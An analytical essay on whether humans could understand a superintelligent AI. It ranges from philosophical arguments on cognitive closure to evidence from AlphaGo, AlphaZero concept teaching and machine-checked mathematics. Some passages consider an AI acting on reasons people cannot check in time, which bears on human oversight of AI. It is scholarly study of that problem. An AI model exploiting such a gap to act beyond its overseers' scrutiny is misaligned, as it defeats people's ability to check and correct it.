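McGinn describes a mind that knows there is a question it cannot answer. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers a more thorough ignorance. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot understand our questions about physical reality or our answers, and has no concept of a question. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) asks whether we similarly lack other tools of thought as basic as the question. He sets aside Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent system of mathematics above a certain strength leaves some truths unproved. People discovered that limit and can describe it, so they can evidently conceive of it.

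His first argument is that brains use more energy per gram than any other organ except the heart and liver, so natural selection should remove mental abilities that are not useful enough to justify the energy they use. That would leave people with about the minimum that a social omnivore needed in the African forest and savanna. If a complete science requires an ability that was no use there and is not a by-product of anything useful, people do not have that ability and will never have a complete science.

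This depends heavily on the supposition, which Wolpert calls an assumption. The argument also seems to rule out abilities that people have. Nobody on the savanna needed quantum physics, so the same reasoning predicts that people could not do it. Wolpert takes this difficulty seriously, and suggests that a feedback loop between language and technology carried people far beyond what survival required. He suspects that the loop has only enlarged the abilities we began with, without adding new kinds. That may be so, but once by-products and tools can extend a mind this far, we can no longer infer the limit of that extension from the brain's energy budget.

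### A thousand deficient species

Wolpert's next argument is statistical. We can confidently say that every other species that has ever lived lacks some of the abilities needed to understand physical reality, because none of its members can follow certain parts of our own science. We cannot say this about ourselves, but if every other species lacks some of these abilities, we very likely do too. Wolpert calls the reasoning crude and says that it follows the lines of Laplace's rule of succession.

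The rule works as follows. Let *θ* be the unknown share of species that have a deficiency, and start by treating every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of finding *n* deficient species in a row is then *θⁿ* for a given *θ*. Averaging over all values, the probability that the next species is deficient as well is

∫*θⁿ*⁺¹d*θ* / ∫*θⁿ*d*θ* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Wolpert speaks of billions of species, but 1,000 are enough to illustrate the rule. With that many, the rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%, that people have a deficiency.

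The rule is valid only if the species are exchangeable, which means that we know nothing in advance that sets one of them apart from the others. None of the same 1,000 species can prove Pythagoras's theorem, so the rule gives a probability of 99.9% that people cannot prove it either. Nobody would accept that result, because we know something relevant about people. That knowledge is also relevant to Wolpert's question, although it doesn't settle it. If we count only other species that have developed written mathematics, *n* is 0 and the rule gives ½, the probability it assigns when there is no evidence. Related species also aren't separate pieces of evidence, so a thousand species of beetle probably provide little more evidence than one.

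Another problem is that Wolpert judges other species by whether they can understand science that humans created. We would find 1,000 species that fail this test whether humans could understand everything or had severe limits of their own. The failures are therefore little evidence of which is true.

A more modest argument holds up despite these objections. Evolution normally produces limited minds, so anyone who thinks ours is an exception should give a reason. That demand is fair, but it is far from justifying the 99.9% figure.

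Wolpert also argues that the range of mental abilities found on Earth has grown over evolutionary time, apart from mass extinctions, so future organisms or machines will probably have kinds of ability that nothing alive today has. This argument is plausible, but it leaves open how much of their thinking those organisms or machines could explain to us.

### Finite strings of symbols

The argument that Wolpert considers more neglected concerns the form of mathematics. All mathematics consists of finite sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is a sequence of five symbols. Ordinary language has the same form, and people developed it for purposes such as swapping stories around a fire after a hunt. Wolpert thinks it would be remarkably lucky if this form were adequate to describe all of reality. An ant that could state the laws of nature only in scent trails might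 also think that scent trails were adequate.

In any given language, most real numbers (those with a possibly endless decimal expansion) have no finite description of their own. An alphabet of *k* symbols has *kᴸ* strings of length *L*, so we could in principle list every finite string in order of length. But Cantor proved that no list can contain all the real numbers.

But people know this, and the proof fits on a page. Mathematicians also study logics in which a single sentence may be infinitely long. Wolpert replies that their papers are finite and only "point at" the infinite structures, which nobody takes in directly. This is true, but it sets such a high standard for conceiving of something that nobody meets it even for a million separate objects.

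A more serious difficulty is that a digital computer also works on finite strings of symbols, so a superintelligence running on one would have the same limit as we do. This argument therefore doesn't establish the gap between people and the machine that the inability argument depends on. Wolpert discusses machines that could compute what no ordinary computer can, but they remain speculative.

He also notices that his own essay is a finite string of English sentences. If such strings leave out part of reality, the omitted part might contain something that refutes him. He answers that a mere possibility is no reason to disbelieve an argument, just as mathematicians trust their theorems although they cannot prove within their system that it is free of contradictions. This is reasonable, but his critics can likewise reply that the mere possibility of inconceivable truths is no reason to believe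 that any exist.

### Humans who serve ants

People who worry about superintelligence are usually more concerned with what it might do than with the nature of reality. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that it would probably have options that people could not have thought of, which would make it hard to instruct sensibly even if it were willing to obey. No one can give a direct example of such an option, because anyone who described it would have thought of it. So Conitzer writes imaginary memoirs by humans who are "aligned" with ants, meaning that they do what ants want as ants conceive of it.

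In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that stretch to the horizon, release them beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans spear it. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

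Another memoir adds a safeguard that limits the humans to actions ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans lead infected ants away from the nest. They could develop a drug against it, but the rule forbids this because a drug is too far from anything an ant could understand. As a result, many colonies collapse.

In the last memoir, the humans try to do what the ants would want if the ants understood everything that humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences rules that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want, because an ant that could follow the question would be a very different creature.

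The memoirs illustrate the idea of an option outside someone's concepts unusually clearly, because an ant cannot learn what a farm is. An agent, by contrast, may be cognitively uncontainable for people simply because nobody has explained its strategies to them. The memoirs cannot establish that the gap between people and a superintelligence would be like the gap between ants and people, which Conitzer assumes for the sake of discussion. He also considers the possibility that a superintelligence would understand each subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as several generations could between them. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He thinks it unlikely that human intelligence is already near a maximum, given how recently humans appeared, and does not see how anyone could be confident that we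 can learn everything important. As evidence of a limit, he mentions that people still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

His point about examples is correct, but it supports neither side. People will only ever think of finitely many whole numbers, so there are some that no one will ever think of, yet we can't give an example of one without thinking of it. The lack of examples is therefore no evidence against unthinkable options. However, we can prove that such numbers exist without giving an example, while the case for unthinkable options rests on the comparison with animals, which is much weaker.

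### True theories that never feel right

The philosophers Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, also use quantum physics as their favourite example, but draw the opposite lesson from it. They distinguish two meanings of "understanding". One is having an accurate theory of something, and the other is having an intuitive grasp of a theory, so that it seems to make sense. A student can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, very well and still be wrong about the solar system. Conversely, hardly anyone finds it intelligible that a particle can be in two places at once, as it can according to quantum theory, but physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe such particles accurately.

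They accuse McGinn of switching from one meaning to the other. He wanted to show that people can never have the true theory of consciousness, but he described a feeling that the head spins and the link between brain and mind is eerie. Even if people never lose that feeling, they might still find the right theory and test it. Conitzer's use of quantum physics has the same problem, because it shows a failure of intuition in a field where people have a very successful theory.

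Intuitions can also change. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observed that people once found it just as absurd that the earth moves or that organisms too small to see can kill them.

They say a limit counts as cognitive closure only if it comes from the mind itself (and not from, say, the distance of a galaxy), holds in principle, and is complete. They conclude that McGinn has not shown that such a limit exists, but concede that they have not ruled one out. The example of quantum theory could not rule one out, because people did manage to find that theory.

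### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. He reasons that a brain can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so another mind could be better only in speed and capacity, and we can add to both with technology. He compares believing that some things can be explained, but never to us, to believing in the supernatural.

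DragonGod, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument in terms of working memory. Some concepts are too large for anyone to hold in mind at once, but people can work with them using pen and paper or a computer. If something is computable, a person can learn to compute it. One objection is that an ant's nervous system may also be a universal computer in principle, which does not help the ant. DragonGod answers that nobody can teach an ant to carry out arbitrary computations, whereas people invented the idea. On this view, animals crossed a threshold somewhere between the honeybee and the human, and there is no further threshold.

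One reader asked whether this was true of a person with an IQ of 70, and if not, of 80, or of 90. If universality is all or nothing, people must acquire it at some score, and it would be strange if ten points made that much difference there but none at any higher score. If it is a matter of degree, it may be possible to have more of it than the cleverest person alive. A defender could say that nearly everybody has it and that people differ only in speed and interest. This implies that a very slow learner would eventually master quantum field theory, given a long enough life. No one can run that experiment, although studies of what people learn from superhuman machines test a small part of the claim.

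Another reader replied that a chimpanzee could have made the same argument while looking at an ant, shortly before humans arrived. Chimpanzees don't make arguments, which is roughly DragonGod's point, but the reply raises the awkward possibility that people lack some ability a greater mind would have and don't notice it is missing. A third reader compared this to a way of writing numbers that can express every whole number but not a half, and whose users might think it complete.

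### Following any program

Yampolskiy (2019), on the other side of the dispute, also draws on the theory of computation. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of some of a superintelligence's decisions. One of his reasons is that simpler classes of automata, which are idealised computing machines, cannot recognise some patterns that more complex classes can. He thinks people would be in a similar position with respect to a superintelligence.

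A standard example is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one with *k* states has to check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. As it counts from 0 to *k* a's, it passes through *k* + 1 stages with only *k* states available, so it must be in the same state after two different counts, *i* and *j*. From then on it processes both the same way, so if it correctly accepts *i* a's followed by *i* b's, it also wrongly accepts *j* a's followed by *i* b's. A Turing machine can do the check because it can write on an unlimited tape.

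A person with a pencil and enough paper can match a's with b's in a string of any length, by making a mark for each a and crossing one off for each b. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating on paper. Such a person can follow any program, just as someone could in principle work through Deep Blue's by hand. So a patient human with unlimited supplies could run any ordinary program that a superintelligence could. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that people and superintelligent systems are in the same class "given infinite time", but that people will fail in practice.

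In practice, people would not have time to follow some reasoning, even if they could understand every step. An ordinary computer can finish a program of a billion steps in a second or so, but a person working through one step a second without sleep would need about 32 years. Yampolskiy imagines a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies to each of the first 11 moves, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play to check. Any club player could follow each line, but checking them all at one minute per line, eight hours a day, would take about a year.

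He also argues that a human brain has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully understand a mind that has more. It follows that a person cannot hold a complete copy of the larger mind, but they might still understand it in the ordinary sense, as engineers understand bridges without tracking every atom of steel. People rarely meet, or need to meet, his standard of complete and perfectly accurate understanding.

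Still, the ability to follow any program supports Deutsch and DragonGod less than it might seem to. Someone could carry out a billion instructions correctly without ever discovering whether the program was playing chess or forecasting the weather. The person with the pencil refutes the argument from automata, but being able to execute every computation does not imply being able to understand every idea. The two sides disagree about understanding, which the theory of computation does little to explain.

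### Three ceilings

When people say that a superintelligence would be "beyond us", they may have any of three limits in mind.

| Ceiling | What people cannot do | Would unlimited time and paper help? | Arguments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Form the idea at all, even with the best teaching | No | Nagel on experience; Wolpert and Conitzer by analogy with other species |
| Intuition | Get a feel for a theory that they can state and use | Perhaps, as the theory becomes familiar | McGinn on bafflement; the example of quantum physics |
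| Time | Learn or check the idea before it matters | Yes | Yampolskiy on automata and long explanations |

The case for a time ceiling is by far the best supported. Wolpert's point about how much energy brains use probably supports it too, because an organ that has to save energy is likely to be small and slow. DragonGod, who denies that there is a concept ceiling, agrees that an AI might solve problems in a reasonable time that would take people centuries. For people living alongside such an AI, a time ceiling could be nearly as serious as an absolute one. If the AI acts within a day on reasons that take us a year to check, we won't understand them in time unless we can make it wait.

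Nagel's argument is the only fairly direct one for a concept ceiling, and it covers what experiences are like. The comparisons with other species make it reasonable to suspect that people could never conceive of some theories and strategies either, but they don't show how many there are or whether they would matter. The second premise of the inability argument needs a concept ceiling on strategies in particular, which nobody has shown to exist. A defender could drop the words "however long it tries" and claim only a time ceiling. The revised premise would be much easier to defend and would still imply that people could not keep up with a superintelligence.

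A limit on human understanding would not explain why people neglect the prospect of superintelligence. If the limit is time, they can still easily grasp that a system produces plans faster than anyone can check them. If the limit is intuition, they can still use a theory that they find bizarre. If the limit is concepts, they can still believe that something lies beyond it, as they believe that bats have experiences. The exception is a limit like that of Wolpert's paramecium, which has no idea that there is anything to ask. People are not in that condition with regard to superintelligence, because they have been discussing it since the 1960s.

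### Finding out which ceiling a speaker means

The following questions are for someone who says that a superintelligence would be beyond human understanding. They work best in this order because the early ones filter out claims that are not about a limit on human minds.

1. *What exactly would people fail to understand?* If the answer is what it would be like to be the system, the claim is about experience and has no direct bearing on what the system will do.
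2. *Would a missing fact or instrument put it right?* If so, people lack information, as Comte did before the spectroscope, and there is no ceiling.
3. *Would the superintelligence itself escape the limit?* If not, the limit applies to every agent and gives the machine no advantage.
4. *Could people manage it with unlimited paper, computers and time?* If so, the speaker means a time ceiling, and should say how long people would need and how long they would have.
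5. *Could people write down the correct theory and use it, even if it never made sense to them?* If so, the speaker means an intuition ceiling.
6. *If the answer to both of the last two questions is no, what is the evidence?* The speaker means a concept ceiling. Because nobody can give an example, ask for an argument that does more than compare us with animals, and ask what would change the speaker's mind.
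7. *Which people?* A limit on one person working alone may not apply to a research group, or to several generations of them.

"Nobody really understands quantum mechanics" usually means that the theory is unintuitive, while "No one could check every step of its reasoning" means that checking would take too long. "We would be like ants to it" could mean any of the three, and a speaker who has not considered the fourth question may not know which one they mean.

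## Whether people can understand a superior result once it is shown to them

Nobody can give an example of an idea beyond all human minds, but programs have now produced many ideas in Go, chess and mathematics that people had not thought of. There is some record of how well people understood these ideas afterwards.

"Understanding" a result can mean at least three different things, which an example from school mathematics helps distinguish. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

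- **Checking** is establishing that the result is right. It holds for *n* = 1, and if it holds for *n*, then adding the next odd number gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². A pupil can confirm every line of this and still wonder what squares have to do with it.
- **Following** is seeing why the result is right. If the pupil lays out *n*² counters in a square, she needs another row, another column and a corner to make the next square, which is 2*n* + 1 counters. Each odd number is the border that turns one square into the next.
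- **Using** is applying the idea unaided to something new. Asked for 21 + 23 + … + 39, the pupil takes a square with sides of 10 away from one with sides of 20 and gets 400 − 100 = 300.

A person can have any of these without the others. Many pupils use the formula without having followed a proof, and someone who finds the picture convincing may never have checked it.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of its stones at the bottom of the board and played next to a lone white stone on the fifth line from the edge. The commentators could not begin to evaluate the move, according to a Wired report quoted in *The sadness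 and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016). Fan Hui, the European champion, said "It's not a human move." Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply, according to another passage of the report, quoted in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (Tsai, 2016). Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

Opinion changed within hours. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) quotes Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, praising the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening. On the same day, Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, gave a reason for the move. On move 15, AlphaGo had made a small threat that professionals usually save for much later. Moves 29 and 37 made that early threat worthwhile, and AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory in the area. By September, Fan and two leading Chinese professionals had published what the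 American Go E-Journal (2016) described as an exhaustive analysis of the whole match, including AlphaGo's assessments during play.

Kierulf could explain move 37 in terms that Go players already had, although the move at first looked like a case of strong uncontainability, in which observers cannot recognise a strategy as good even after seeing it.

However, everyone who praised move 37 that evening knew that AlphaGo had won. Three days later Lee won the fourth game after his own move 78, which Redmond called "really brilliant". *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond reviewed the game the next day and became convinced that the move didn't work. It had somehow provoked a fatal mistake by AlphaGo. So a leading expert had admired an unsound move because Lee then won, and the early admiration for move 37 might have had the same cause.

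AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) later ran the game through KataGo, another Go program, which would have made one exchange first and then played the same move as AlphaGo. This is good evidence that the move was sound, and it doesn't depend on who won. But it only shows that two programs agree, not whether any person understands why the move was sound.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

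Professionals soon started to use AlphaGo's ideas. One was a new way to invade a corner at the point three lines from each edge. The textbook sequence gains territory but gives the opponent a strong position facing the rest of the board, so players had long thought the invasion unsuitable for the opening. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain that AlphaGo leaves out some of the textbook exchanges, which keeps most of the territory and gives away less. At least one professional had already tried AlphaGo's version in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's variations, which most players would have rejected because it lets the opponent build a powerful wall. DeepMind published this account and had an interest in presenting AlphaGo as a good teacher, and a single win is not much evidence that an opening is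 good.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed far more data, covering more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They measured the quality of each decision by having a superhuman program estimate the chance of winning after the person's move and after the move the program would have made. If those chances were 49% and 52%, the person's move was three percentage points worse. This required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per decision. They measured novelty by whether a move had appeared before in the historical record.

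Shin and colleagues found that professional players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves also became more frequent and became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs may have led players to break with tradition and explore.

The timing fits that account, but there is no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. Also, because a program scores the moves, a player who memorises the openings it rates highly will do well on this measure whether or not she understands them. Griffin (2026) raises a similar worry in the title *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. The rise in novelty counts slightly against simple copying, since a move stops being new once other players have copied it. But a move copied from a program would still count as novel if no human had played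 it before. The study is fairly good evidence that professionals use superhuman ideas, but weak evidence that they understand them. It would help to know how well these players do once an opponent leaves the lines they have prepared.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a test of teaching. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers looked for ideas in its network that human games seemed to lack, then tried to teach them to people. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each chess position.

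1. *Choose hard positions.* They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and kept the positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Ideas found there are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
2. *Extract a candidate idea.* For each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. Let *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ be the network's activity *t* moves into the better and the worse line. They looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step. Such a *v* measures something the better line has more of, and making it small strips out what is irrelevant. (If the better line avoids something, the inequality is reversed.)
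3. *Test whether a network can learn it.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They compared this with training on random positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. *Test whether it is new.* They asked whether *v* was easier to rebuild from the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games than on the same number from human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of what was left, so fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates survived both tests.
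5. *Teach people.* Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, solved puzzles based on three or four ideas each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

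| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 |

Correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if the lessons did nothing and each player was equally likely to get better or worse. This suggests the lessons helped, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, which could easily be luck. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones, since the researchers could not guarantee equal difficulty. They compared the network's progress with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied ordinary puzzles for comparison, so some of the gain may come from practice at guessing the kind of move AlphaZero plays. On the other hand, the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's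 move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can drive it away, then retreats it to a square it could have reached immediately. The grandmaster had moved it straight there. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained that the detour was clever because it provoked the pawn's advance, which prevents one of Black's good plans and gives White's pawns something to attack. The weakness left by the advance also makes a queen sacrifice work in one line of play, and without it White would be lost. This player found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles on that idea before the lesson, and in two out of four afterwards.

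Another lesson, on gaining space while behind in material, failed. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. The player had considered the move but rejected it because of a reply that AlphaZero judged harmless. Schut and colleagues think the idea may be inherently difficult and need more examples.

Many of the candidates in the 97.6% were probably noise or applied to only one position, so the figure isn't the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that nobody can learn. But the researchers only tried to teach people ideas that a network had already learned from examples. The study therefore suggests that some superhuman chess ideas are teachable, but doesn't show how many. How alien the ideas were is also debatable. Provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old trick, and the novelty seemed to be mostly in how AlphaZero combined it with other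 things.

### How a machine-checked proof works

In games, people can at least use a strong program to check which move is better, but new mathematics has had no equivalent check. OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems early in 2026 and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, partly removes that difficulty.

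Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's notation, where every term has an exact definition. The proof is a chain of steps, each of which must follow from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems already proved, by one of a few fixed rules. A short core program checks each step against these rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. An author who wants to leave a gap has to mark it with the word "sorry". If the proof passes with no "sorry" in it, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever or whatever wrote it.

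None of this requires anyone to know why the theorem is true. The core program only matches patterns, like the person who follows a program on paper without knowing what it is for. The reader has to trust the core program, which many people have examined, and read the statement of the theorem, but can skip the proof.

People can still make errors when reading the statement. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A theorem about differences could therefore pass the check without meaning what its author intended. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* says that experts still have to judge the translation into code and whether the result is new or important.

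On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from a version of its model Astra, on problems that had each been open for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments, while staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean proofs contained no "sorry", the placeholder for an unproved step. In a company blog post, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), noze says it has no standing to comment on the results and discusses only how they are guaranteed. Most readers are in the same position, but they can have good reason to believe all ten theorems without following any of them.

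### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Mathematicians have not confirmed these claims, and the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed them.

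About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the other 58%, somebody has to read the argument to check it. OpenAI has acknowledged that unformalised results could contain errors, and some did. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2%, were withdrawn or revised within a day of publication. This figure isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody has yet checked the rest.

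Following the arguments seems to be harder than checking them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper that supposedly solved one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. The article also reports that an older OpenAI model, when asked about the release, called at least one prominent result a hallucination. A chatbot's opinion is not a check, and the status of that result is still open.

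It is unclear how typical the colleague's experience was, since this is one second-hand anecdote, from the first few days, about one paper. Mint reports a more general complaint that the solutions may not be clear enough for others to build on. OpenAI seems to accept part of the criticism. It has promised better exposition in future releases and will pay for workshops on understanding major AI results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. So far it has released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. People edited the paper on one famous problem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable.

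The sheer volume of the release is also a difficulty, and it creates a time ceiling in the earlier sense. If a specialist needed two weeks to work through each family, which is optimistic for a major result, the whole release would take them about 14 years. Several hundred mathematicians could share the work and finish in weeks, if they had nothing else to do and no further release arrived.

### What successes and failures can prove

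One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people can never understand a more capable agent's reasons. The grandmaster's explanation of the bishop's detour is one, and Kierulf's explanation of move 37 is another. Move 37 is therefore a poor example of something humans cannot comprehend, though people cite it as one.

The inability argument has a more careful premise, that a *sufficiently* capable agent has reasons we cannot represent. A defender can say that AlphaGo and AlphaZero were not capable enough, and no success in understanding their play will refute that. But the defender then needs other evidence for the premise and an account of how capable an agent has to be.

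These successes may not carry over to a superintelligence. People invented the rules of both games and already had words for most of what the programs did. Every game ends with a clear result, which tends to expose a wrong explanation. The learners were among the best players in the world, and a beginner would probably have learned little from the same puzzles. In a field like politics or business, a plan may take years to succeed or fail, many other things affect the outcome, and nobody can rerun the plan with one step changed. People given a false explanation of a superhuman plan in such a field could go on believing it.

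Failures are at least as hard to interpret. The mathematician who could not read the manuscript may have met an idea too hard for him, but much more likely the paper was badly written or needed more than an afternoon to understand. Mathematicians also find many papers written by people unreadable, particularly outside their own speciality. To show that a result is beyond people, someone would have to try several good explanations on several experts over a long period, and even then a better teacher might succeed later. None of the failures described here was tested nearly that thoroughly.

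### Finding out which achievement a person has reached

People often say, and easily believe, that they understand a result when they have only heard that it is right. Each achievement needs its own test, because something else can be mistaken for it.

| Achievement | Test | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Tell the result from copies with an error in them | Trust in whoever produced it, or in a good outcome |
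| Following | Say what would change if a condition were different | Repeating an explanation |
| Using | Solve new problems without help | Memory, or practice at the same kind of puzzle |

The following procedure works for one person and one result:

1. *Take a baseline.* Before showing the result, give the person some problems that it would help to solve. Otherwise nobody can say later what they learned from it.
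2. *Ask what the result claims.* The person should state it in their own words, including its conditions. With a Lean proof, this means reading the formal statement and its definitions. Someone who can't do this doesn't yet know what has been checked.
3. *Test checking.* Prepare five pairs, each with a correct argument and a copy containing a planted error, and ask which is which. A person who guesses will get all five right only one time in 32. Hide where the arguments came from and how things turned out, so that nobody can rely on reputation or hindsight. If the person relies on a program to do the checking, record that the program checked the result and the person trusted it.
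4. *Test following.* Change one condition and ask what happens. In the chess example, put the pawn back on its original square and ask whether the queen sacrifice still works. A person who has only memorised the explanation will usually have no answer.
5. *Test using.* Give the person new problems, and include some where the idea looks relevant but doesn't apply. Someone who has learned only that AlphaZero likes a certain kind of move will play it in those as well. If possible, compare the scores with those of people who spent the same time on ordinary practice.
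6. *If the person fails, change the lesson before blaming the learner.* Try a clearer explanation, more examples, more time and other learners, and record how much of each was needed. If people succeed eventually, that record shows how long the idea takes to learn, which matters if a machine is going to act on it sooner.

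## Recognising ability greater than one's own

Someone who cannot follow a superior result may still be able to tell that whoever produced it is more capable. The beginner at the chessboard did this by noticing who won. If she had not known who won, she would have had to judge the moves themselves, which is much harder.

### When judging takes the same skill as doing

A person uses the same knowledge of grammar to judge whether a sentence is grammatical as she would to write one. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), the psychologist David Dunning argues that many tasks are like this, so the gaps in knowledge that lead people to make mistakes also prevent them from noticing those mistakes or other people's better choices.

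Suppose a judge can answer 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. She has no answer key, so she marks other people's answers against her own. If an expert gets 90% right and the two make unrelated errors, the expert is right in six out of seven of their disagreements, but the judge marks the expert wrong every time. When she disagrees with someone who is guessing, her verdict is wrong only two times in five. Her verdicts on disagreements therefore become less reliable as the other person's ability increases.

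Her marks still contain some information. If she is right with probability *j* and the other person with probability *t*, she will on average give that person a mark of

*jt* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *t*).

A weak judge who marks papers against her own answers might give an expert 58% and a guesser 50% on average, so over enough questions she would rank them correctly. But she would give her own paper 100%, so she could never recognise anyone as better than herself.

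A systematic misconception is worse than the scattered errors assumed in the model. In a well-known logic puzzle, people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and must say which ones they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. Dunning reports that, among people who approached all ten puzzles of this type in the same way, 28 got every one right and 8 got every one wrong. On average, the first group thought they had solved 8.9 puzzles and the second group 8.3. Someone who chose A and 4 every time, and marked a perfect paper by the same reasoning, would give it zero.

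### Students who graded other students

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people's humour, grammar and logic. People in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. This is the Dunning–Kruger effect. It concerns how people judge themselves, but one of the paper's four studies also examined how they judge others.

Students took a grammar test and estimated how well they had done. Several weeks later the researchers invited back the best and worst quarters, gave each student five tests completed by their peers, and asked them to grade the tests and assess how competent each peer was. The best students judged their peers' grammar much more accurately than the worst students did. Both groups then rated themselves again, as percentiles:

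| Group | Rating | Before grading | After grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | Grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Best quarter | Test performance | 69.5 | 79.7 |
| Worst quarter | Grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| Worst quarter | Test performance | 60.5 | 65.4 |

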